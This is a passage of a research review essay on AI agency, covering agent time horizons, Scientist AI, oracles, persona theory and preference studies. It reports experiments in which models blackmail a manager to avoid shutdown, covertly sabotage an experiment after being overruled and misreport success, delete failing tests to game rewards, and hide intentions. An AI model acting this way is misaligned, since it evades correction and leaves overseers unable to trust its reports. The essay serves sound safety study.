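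For strategic decisions, he argues, people have more time, the stakes are higher, and it may be unclear what counts as success. An AI that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options. People can also approve in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for immediate counterstrikes. Even in an emergency that nobody had planned for, a leader could choose quickly from a list of good options.

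The arithmetic behind Gwern's argument supports Drexler here. If a board takes a week to choose a plan that will take five years to carry out, removing the board would save less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The example of advanced chess is harder to answer, since the directors might keep choosing the worst option on the list. But a company has no fixed goal like checkmate, so directors who disagree with the AI may just want something different for the company.

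Drexler's argument works best for big decisions that come one at a time. Software that sets a company's prices, answers its customers and orders its stock makes only small decisions, but over a few years they may shape the company more than anything the board discusses. The directors could still change course, but doing so would become more expensive as the company lost the staff who used to do this work.

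### Longer tasks in 2026

Soares was writing about systems that could not do long tasks, and this has changed quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

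The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would turn 27 hours into about 12 or about 62. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had similar doubts about an earlier estimate of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide partly because METR had few very long tasks to test models on.

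Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A company that relied on the test results to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised could find that it fails much more often than expected.

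Models are weaker still when a task calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Learning by trial and error works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder when success takes years to confirm or nobody can define it. This gives companies a practical reason to leave strategic decisions to people, at least until the models improve.

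These results support part of what Soares said. A model that completes a day's worth of software engineering has to recover from errors and return to its task, so it wants to finish, in his sense of the word. But a time horizon doesn't measure whether the model would keep that aim after someone gave it a different one.

### Agents on sale

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. Developers released or substantially upgraded 24 of them in 2024 and 2025. Some began closer to tools, including ChatGPT, which came out in 2022 and later gained the ability to act. The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the system and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches.

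| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants that can use other software | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 |
| Agents that operate a web browser or device | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 |
| Business agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during design, often 3 to 5 in use |

The index can't show what share of all AI products are agents, because Staufer and colleagues included only products that met their definition of an agent. They also relied on public information and did not test the agents themselves. Their definition requires an agent to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money". But a product could meet this requirement by reliably using other software three times without step-by-step instructions, which is far short of what a paperclip maximiser would do.

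Developers require human approval for some agents and actions but not others. Some browser agents ask for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, goes ahead once the user has made a request. Business agents from the software company HubSpot need approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it. Drexler would expect roughly this practice of asking people only about the riskiest steps, and Gwern predicted that people would be removed from the other steps.

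Two prominent consumer agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, came later. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both can get access to users' emails, logins and calendars. Dots also connect to the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) describes Dots as always on, each with its own computer in the cloud. They can also begin tasks without being asked. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made Dots available to more users in December, little more than two months after their launch.

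### Standing instructions

An agent that is always on doesn't quite fit Drexler's definition of a service, which has a limited time to do its job. But running continuously doesn't give a system a final goal. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to keep her Fridays free. It may turn down invitations for months, so it has a lasting aim of a sort. If she then cancels the instruction, an assistant that was only following it will stop. An agent with free Fridays as its final goal would have a reason to make the instruction hard to cancel, or at least to hide invitations from her.

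The consumer agents of 2026 look more like the assistant that stops. They are bounded services because users set their jobs and can change them, but they no longer have a clear time limit. Some business agents have lost that limit in a different way. Each run handles one new email or database change and then ends, but the trigger stays in place, so the agent starts again when the next email arrives. Staufer and colleagues found six agents that can work this way without human involvement during a task.

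Someone still has to be able to cancel the instruction. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four others that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole system, so a manager who suspects that one agent is misbehaving has to decide whether stopping it is worth halting all the others.

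## Building capable systems without agency

A stop button matters less if the system isn't trying to achieve anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without preferring any particular outcome. Karnofsky had a similar hope for tool AI, but he never explained how to train a network that has no goals. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author and one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, tries to explain how this could be done.

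### Three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances, because they cannot move or speak. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimates how likely a photo is to show a cat has no such preference, but it gains one if its developers make cats count twice as much as dogs.

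They claim that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in order to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals and do nothing except report probabilities. Restricting two of the three is a sensible precaution, because each comes in degrees and even reporting probabilities can give a system a lot of influence. For example, a forecast that every bank follows could move more money than most agents ever handle.

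### Averaging over explanations

Scientist AI has two components. The world model generates theories about what causes what. The inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that *Y* is true.

Each theory gets a weight that depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. The simplicity part halves with every extra bit (a 0 or 1) needed to write the theory down. If *D* is the data and *L(T)* is the length of theory *T* in bits, the weight is

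P(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2<sup>−*L(T)*</sup> × P(*D* | *T*)

and the answer is the average of what all the theories predict:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

This version assumes that the question itself is not evidence for one theory over another.

Suppose a water company asks whether a new disinfectant will kill fish. According to theory A, sunlight destroys the chemical before it reaches the river. Theory B is the same, except that the chemical survives in muddy water. This exception makes B two bits longer, so B starts out a quarter as likely as A, but the company's test results are twice as likely if B is true.

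| Theory | Weight before the data | Probability of the data | Product | Weight after the data | Chance of dead fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 2/3 | 2% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 1/3 | 60% |

A system that picked the likelier theory would give the company a risk of 2%. Weighting each theory by its probability gives 2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 60%, or about 21%. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training often leads networks to rely on a single theory in this way, because a network can do just as well in training by settling on one of several explanations that fit the data.

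Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a 21% chance happen about 21% of the time. Averaging over theories improves calibration only if at least one theory is close to the truth. If the disinfectant kills the insects that the fish eat, and none of the world model's theories include this, the 21% estimate could be badly wrong.

No computer could average over every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average by training on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page. Playing well takes a large network, but that network can train on as many generated games as the available computing power allows. More computing power should therefore make Scientist AI more accurate, whereas Bengio and colleagues fear it makes agents more dangerous. The rules of Go were known in advance, however,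 and they admit that such methods have been less successful when a system has to learn the rules itself. They also admit that researchers had tried the methods they favour only on short theories in particular fields.

Much of the data would be text that people wrote, some of it false. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose using software to label such text as something that a particular person or group said. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society has said the earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but the system would have to estimate for itself whether the earth is doing so. They hope that a system trained to explain why people say things will not pick up those people's motives, as it might if it learned to imitate them. The paper lists what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished method for it.

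### How goals could return

A forecasting AI could develop the goal of being accurate over the long run, which would give it a reason to make the world more predictable. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people read its answers. They call this consequence invariance. Developers would have to follow the rule too. A company would break it by releasing two versions and keeping the one whose users made more money, even if nothing in the training program referred to money.

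A hidden aim could also influence a system's answers to contradictory questions, such as how likely a flood is if it rains all day and doesn't rain at all. The probability of an answer given a premise is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the premise, and here that gives 0/0. Every answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, so training would not penalize the system for giving the one that served the hidden aim. The remedy is for the system to refuse questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

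Scientist AI would also start afresh with each question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that questions not mention the AI.

They also consider theories that explain the data but contain a hidden agenda. An agenda that takes ten extra bits to describe would make a theory 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times less likely. But a hidden agenda might take few extra bits, because any good theory of the world must already describe people who scheme, and little may need to be added to turn that description into something that schemes. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

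The network could also develop an internal search with its own goal, the mesa-optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described. The 2026 paper's main theorem addresses this possibility, along with other ways that training could go wrong:

probability of a dangerous network ≤ *C* × *R*

To find *R*, one would sort randomly initialised networks into groups with similar total error and take the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

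Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a system checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm results only if it wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the share could be vastly larger, because a network with one bad goal could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

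They answer that training gives no signal pointing towards such a network. That is plausible, and it is a difference from training that rewards results. But nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice, and the theorem follows in a few lines of algebra from the assumption that *C* has a limit. The theorem is more useful as a statement of what researchers would need to show than as evidence that the danger is small.

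### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a system with no hidden goal may have to choose between several correct answers, because a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose an AI publishes the chance of a petrol shortage next week. Drivers buy petrol as usual if the forecast is below 50%, but rush to fill their tanks if it is higher.

| Published forecast | What drivers do | Actual chance of a shortage |
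|---|---|---|
| 10% | Buy as usual | 10% |
| 30% | Buy as usual | 10% |
| 60% | Rush to fill up | 95% |
| 95% | Rush to fill up | 95% |

Both 10% and 95% turn out to be correct if published. In general, a forecast *q* is consistent with its own effects if

*q* = P(shortage | the AI publishes *q*)

There may be several such forecasts or none. For instance, if drivers responded to a high forecast by cycling to work, a warning could prevent the shortage it predicted.

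An AI rewarded for accuracy would do better to publish 95% than 10%. Suppose its penalty is the square of the difference between its forecast and the result, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. If it publishes 10%, its average penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If it publishes 95%, its average penalty is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. The AI need not have any goal involving petrol to benefit from starting the panic, because a near-certain shortage is easier to predict.

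In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way round this called the counterfactual oracle. A random device seals some of the oracle's answers, say 1 in 100, so that nobody reads them. A machine later scores each sealed answer by comparing it with what happened. Answers that people read get no score. Since the oracle has no way to predict which answers will be sealed, it scores highest by always predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

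| Forecast | Average penalty if published and scored | Average penalty if sealed and scored |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.8125 |

When the forecast is sealed, there is no panic and the chance of a shortage stays at 10%. A forecast of 95% would now be very inaccurate, so the oracle forecasts 10% every time. It gains nothing from how drivers react when they read the forecast.

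The drawback is that people get a forecast for a world in which nobody read it. An oracle might predict 10,000 cases of measles in a city that then reads the forecast, vaccinates its children and has only 500. The forecast is a valuable warning but a poor guide to how many hospital beds the city will need. The method also doesn't suit requests for things like a new reactor design. Nobody would build a design that stayed sealed, so there would be nothing to score. The method also removes a bad incentive only from an oracle that aims for a high score. If an oracle had learned some other goal, its answers would still reach a reader 99 times out of 100.

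Scientist AI uses a similar idea without the scoring. Users can ask it for a forecast on the assumption that its answer will be deleted, but this assumption may contradict its other information, which brings back the problem of 0/0. The 2026 design can also predict the effect of publishing each possible forecast. If several would be accurate once published, choosing one also means choosing which future to bring about. Separate software makes that choice by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the least expected harm. Here it would presumably choose 10%.

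Bengio and colleagues use a toy example to explore how far consequence invariance itself prevents steering. A marker moves left or right along a line. If a predictor forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% that it will move right, that becomes the actual probability, so the predictor could steer the marker by choosing its forecasts. If the predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, it can't draw the marker from both sides towards a chosen spot on the right, but it could still hold the marker at the centre. The protection depends on the harmful outcome having a mirror image, and it is hard to say what that would be for a financial crash.

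### Uses, and what exists so far

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to speed up research. It would compare competing theories and suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between them, which people would carry out. In the disinfectant example, that might be a test in muddy water. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if that chance was too high. Finally, it could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An agent asked to help with that might slip a back door into its successor's code.

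The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models to serve as guardrails, even though these models learned by imitating people. Only the long-term plan would involve training a system from scratch.

According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

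So far, LawZero has published much more theory than measurement. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves the testing of its assumptions to future work. As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion adjustable values. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence and asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained. The experiment did not test whether Scientist AI would work, or whether it could predict as well as the best language models.

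### A legal limit on the combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) bases a policy on a similar division. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposes that governments prevent anyone from building systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three, at least until people know how to build them safely and decide together that they want to.

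Powerful tools would remain legal, including self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow. A general system that can advise on almost anything may also be acceptable if people have to approve what it does. Aguirre thinks such tools could transform medicine, science and education, and that their risks would be governable, like those of other powerful technologies.

He proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the limits through those companies and through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems could be exempt. Safety requirements would rise with the risk, and developers would need guarantees that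 people could control the most capable systems before building them.

Aguirre's approach has a practical advantage over Bengio's, because a regulator can check whether a system acts without approval more easily than whether it has a hidden goal. But the limit on computing power only restricts how capable a system can be, not what people use it for, and removing the approval step from a capable adviser may take hardly any computing power. Aguirre's approach would therefore have to rely heavily on the liability rules to stop people from turning tools into agents.

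### Would it be enough?

An AI that only reports probabilities can't book a flight or repair a website, so it would be less useful than an agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that science needs less agency than people assume, since AI has already made great advances in predicting how proteins fold without being an agent. For other work, separate software could propose and carry out actions while the predictor judged their risks. But the researchers accept that the combined system may be an agent, and their safety argument covers only the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of the organization's current research. If customers mostly want those extensions, the hardest safety problem will be in the agentic part of the system, which the safety argument doesn't cover.

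Rivals may build agents anyway, for the commercial and military reasons that already push developers towards them. Bengio proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail on other people's agents. He also hopes countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of the benefits of AI without the risk. Aguirre compares such agreements to those that control nuclear weapons. The guardrail is the more immediate answer, but Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Aguirre puts the industry's spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a non-profit that started with $40 million will struggle to keep up unless its methods are much more efficient or larger developers adopt them.

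Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent with the question-and-act loop that Tallinn worried about, and a better predictor would make the loop more powerful. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the AI to block dangerous questions and answers, which should work as long as the developer controls access. Anyone else with a copy of the network, such as a thief, could leave out the second AI, whether to build an agent or to get help with a weapon. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues also call for strong security, laws and international treaties.

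## Language models: unfamiliar machinery, human-like behaviour

Bengio hopes to build an AI that can explain why people write what they do without picking up their motives. Today's commercial language models started with nearly the opposite training, which rewarded them for continuing a text as its human author would. Companies then trained them to hold conversations and carry out tasks.

A pure text predictor belongs in the grid's non-agent row, and only its output is human-like. Today's models are partway to the agent row, since they can finish tasks, send emails and edit files. Harm from such a system could come from a human-like motive, an alien goal or incoherence.

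### How imitation produces a character

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a large collection of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches it about people. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. By the end of pre-training, it can write lines for a very wide range of characters, real and fictional.

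In post-training, developers adjust the model so that an assistant's replies in conversations with a user become more helpful and less harmful. Marks and colleagues argue on Anthropic's research blog that this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many the model can already portray. On this view, it is reasonable to attribute human psychology to the character but a mistake to attribute it to the network.

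Some of their evidence comes from cases where a model mistakenly spoke as if it were human. Anthropic's model Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have no reason to train for this behaviour, but it makes sense if the model is imitating the people in its training text.

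Imitating human writing can also produce goals that look alien. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a familiar character in human writing, so a model that imitates such writing can play it. The test doesn't show that Claude already had a secret goal, because the researchers' phrase implied that it had one and left the model to fill in what it was.

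Other mistakes don't resemble anything a person would do. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then said in the same reply that it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who thinks water boils at 50°C and has a character repeat the error, even though that character should know the right temperature. The explanation is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as the model writing a good character badly.

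### How a narrow lesson changes the character

The persona account is better at explaining a result from Betley and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe. Betley's team trained models to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models' outputs then included wishes to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

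Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would write such code. In a made-up example, a model initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 2% to it being a malicious one. An honest programmer inserts a flaw into a program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. If the user asks for flawed code, perhaps for a security class, both are equally likely to supply it.

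| Training examples | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2% |
| One flawed program that nobody asked for | 49% | 51% |
| Two flawed programs that nobody asked for | 2% | 98% |
| Two flawed programs that the user asked for | 98% | 2% |

The last row corresponds to a real experiment, in which researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it. The trained models did not become broadly misaligned. Because the code was identical, this is strong evidence that the implied character matters. Another team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that also appears when it reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Misaligned behaviour became more common when they strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it. Still, Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all further training as a calculation of this kind.

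The models in these experiments behaved like villains from human stories, so their failure looks like the result of a human-like motive. But Betley's team deliberately chose the bad code, and a chatbot that says it wants to rule the world hasn't tried to do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training would create such a character or how persistently it would act. A chatbot's character does sometimes change in products that people use. Anthropic gives the example of xAI's Grok, which for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

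### Rewards for results

Reinforcement learning lets a model try something, scores the result and strengthens whatever led to a high score. This can lead the model away from human ways of doing things. Suppose a program fails one of its tests. Imitation would teach the model to write the fix a programmer would typically write, while reinforcement learning strengthens any attempt that passes. If one attempt deletes the failing test and the scoring software doesn't detect the deletion, the model learns to do that too.

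Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, note that this closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes can't understand. They think imitating human text kept earlier models' goals broadly human-like, and that those goals may drift as models train for results.

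An experiment from November 2025 suggests that the drift need not end in alien behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments used in Claude's development. Anthropic's paper was about reward hacking, or earning a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. The result looks much like the insecure-code one. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to cheat, and the model may then have acted like a cheat in a story. But this was one experimental model, and it doesn't show how far much longer training of this kind might move a model from human motives.

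Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can create agency without a human character. For example, a network that starts from random weights and learns Go without human games has nobody to imitate. They still expect training to reuse existing characters where it can, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. It is unclear how much post-training adds. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

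Companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025. Marks and colleagues had no sense that the persona account was becoming a worse guide, but they present this as an impression and give no measurements. They think the account could become less reliable if developers train models for work that no human character does, such as directly operating hundreds of scattered factories.

### Who wants what

Some researchers picture a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the mask is the Assistant character, and the model behind it has alien goals of its own and can stop playing the Assistant. At the other extreme, Marks and colleagues describe the model as something like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own.

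They also describe a possibility in between. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user's replies get shorter, trying a flatterer and then a provocateur until one works. The system as a whole would steer towards keeping the user talking, even though none of the characters wants that. The goal would be simple and easy to guess from the training, so the system would be far from a scheming monster, but researchers who studied the characters one at a time would miss the goal.

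One of their experiments tests whether preferences exist outside the Assistant's own lines. Researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle (heads) and a request for a program to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The text stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and sides of the coin, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The same model before post-training gave the two results roughly even odds.

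The user was speaking, not the Assistant, so a model with no preferences of its own should have given heads and tails equal probability. Something other than the Assistant character might have preferences, or the Assistant's preferences might have affected the model's other predictions. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which explanation is right. In either case, preferring to avoid a request to poison a city is human-like. They also note that outside the chat format, a trained model usually continues text as it did before post-training, which is evidence against a hidden agent with constant aims of its own.

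Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reasons about AI as though it has preferences. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, objects that goal-like behaviour results from a system's training and isn't evidence of independent agency. One reader replied by asking whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing. The answer doesn't affect predictions of harm, which require only Soares's behavioural sense of "want".

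### Ranking five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first.

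Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For instance, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

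Larger models fitted this description better. One simple check is to count circular preferences, like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so random answers would be circular 25% of the time. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. These models also named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time when they answered freely, for example about which painting they would save from a fire.

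Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country. If two countries both had an *a* of 1 but their values of *b* differed by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower *b* would have the same utility as one life in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

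A preference for one's own wellbeing is familiar in people. The exchange rate is stranger, since few people would endorse it and the model's answer to a direct question may contradict it. The preferences of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is why. If so, even the odd rankings would be a by-product of human writing.

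A consistent ranking is different from a goal, because a model can prefer one sentence to another thousands of times without acting to make the preferred one true. A model that cared equally about all lives could show it only by splitting its answers evenly. Larger models were also less favourable to having their values changed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist such changes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their method, still describes the existence of AI values as a matter of debate.

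### Agents in imaginary companies

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) follows up experiments from the year before that placed models in simulated workplaces where they could act. The models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the best-known case, a model handling a fictional company's email learned of a plan to shut it down. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal a manager's private information unless he cancelled the plan.

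Bostrom would expect an agent with almost any goal to resist shutdown, but a model could also resist because it is imitating the AIs in science fiction. The blackmail is consistent with both explanations. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer behave this way. If Anthropic is right about the source, the model was imitating how people imagine an AI with non-human goals would behave.

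One of the 2026 simulations is set in a fictional AI laboratory, where the project leader has overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. The agent believes the experiment would remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so the software ran normally but changed nothing. Gemini reported success and admitted the substitution only after the leader asked pointed questions.

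Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another AI model sorted the results. These are some of the results.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Interference it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

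With so few runs, a count of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a count of zero with a rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues were also looking for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so different models might have failed in a different scenario. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion made it more likely to misbehave.

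The motive for the sabotage looks human-like. It resembles that of an employee who has a moral objection, loses the argument and goes behind the boss's back. Such a motive might even be admirable in some companies, but it would be dangerous in a system that thousands of companies relied on, because they could no longer trust its reports.

Another scenario put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company and has moved $35,000 to himself. In one run, the model sent 11 investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to falsify the board minutes. In a second, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found more evidence, and warned the investors after Marcus told it to stop. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) argues that the 2025 tests mostly asked whether an AI would betray a company, and neglected cases in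 which loyalty to the company conflicts with the law. The three runs show why such cases matter, but it's hard to find one stable motive that explains them all.

### Errors without a plan

Repeated runs can measure this kind of inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around their average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose three assistants must each pay a £100 bill, and we measure error as the average squared difference from £100.

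| Payments over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| £90 or £110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| £100 or £120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The first assistant behaves as though it has the wrong goal. The second has the right target on average but can't hit it.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When the models reasoned or acted for longer, variance accounted for a larger share of their errors. Difficulty could have explained this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more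 incoherent, although about equally accurate.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

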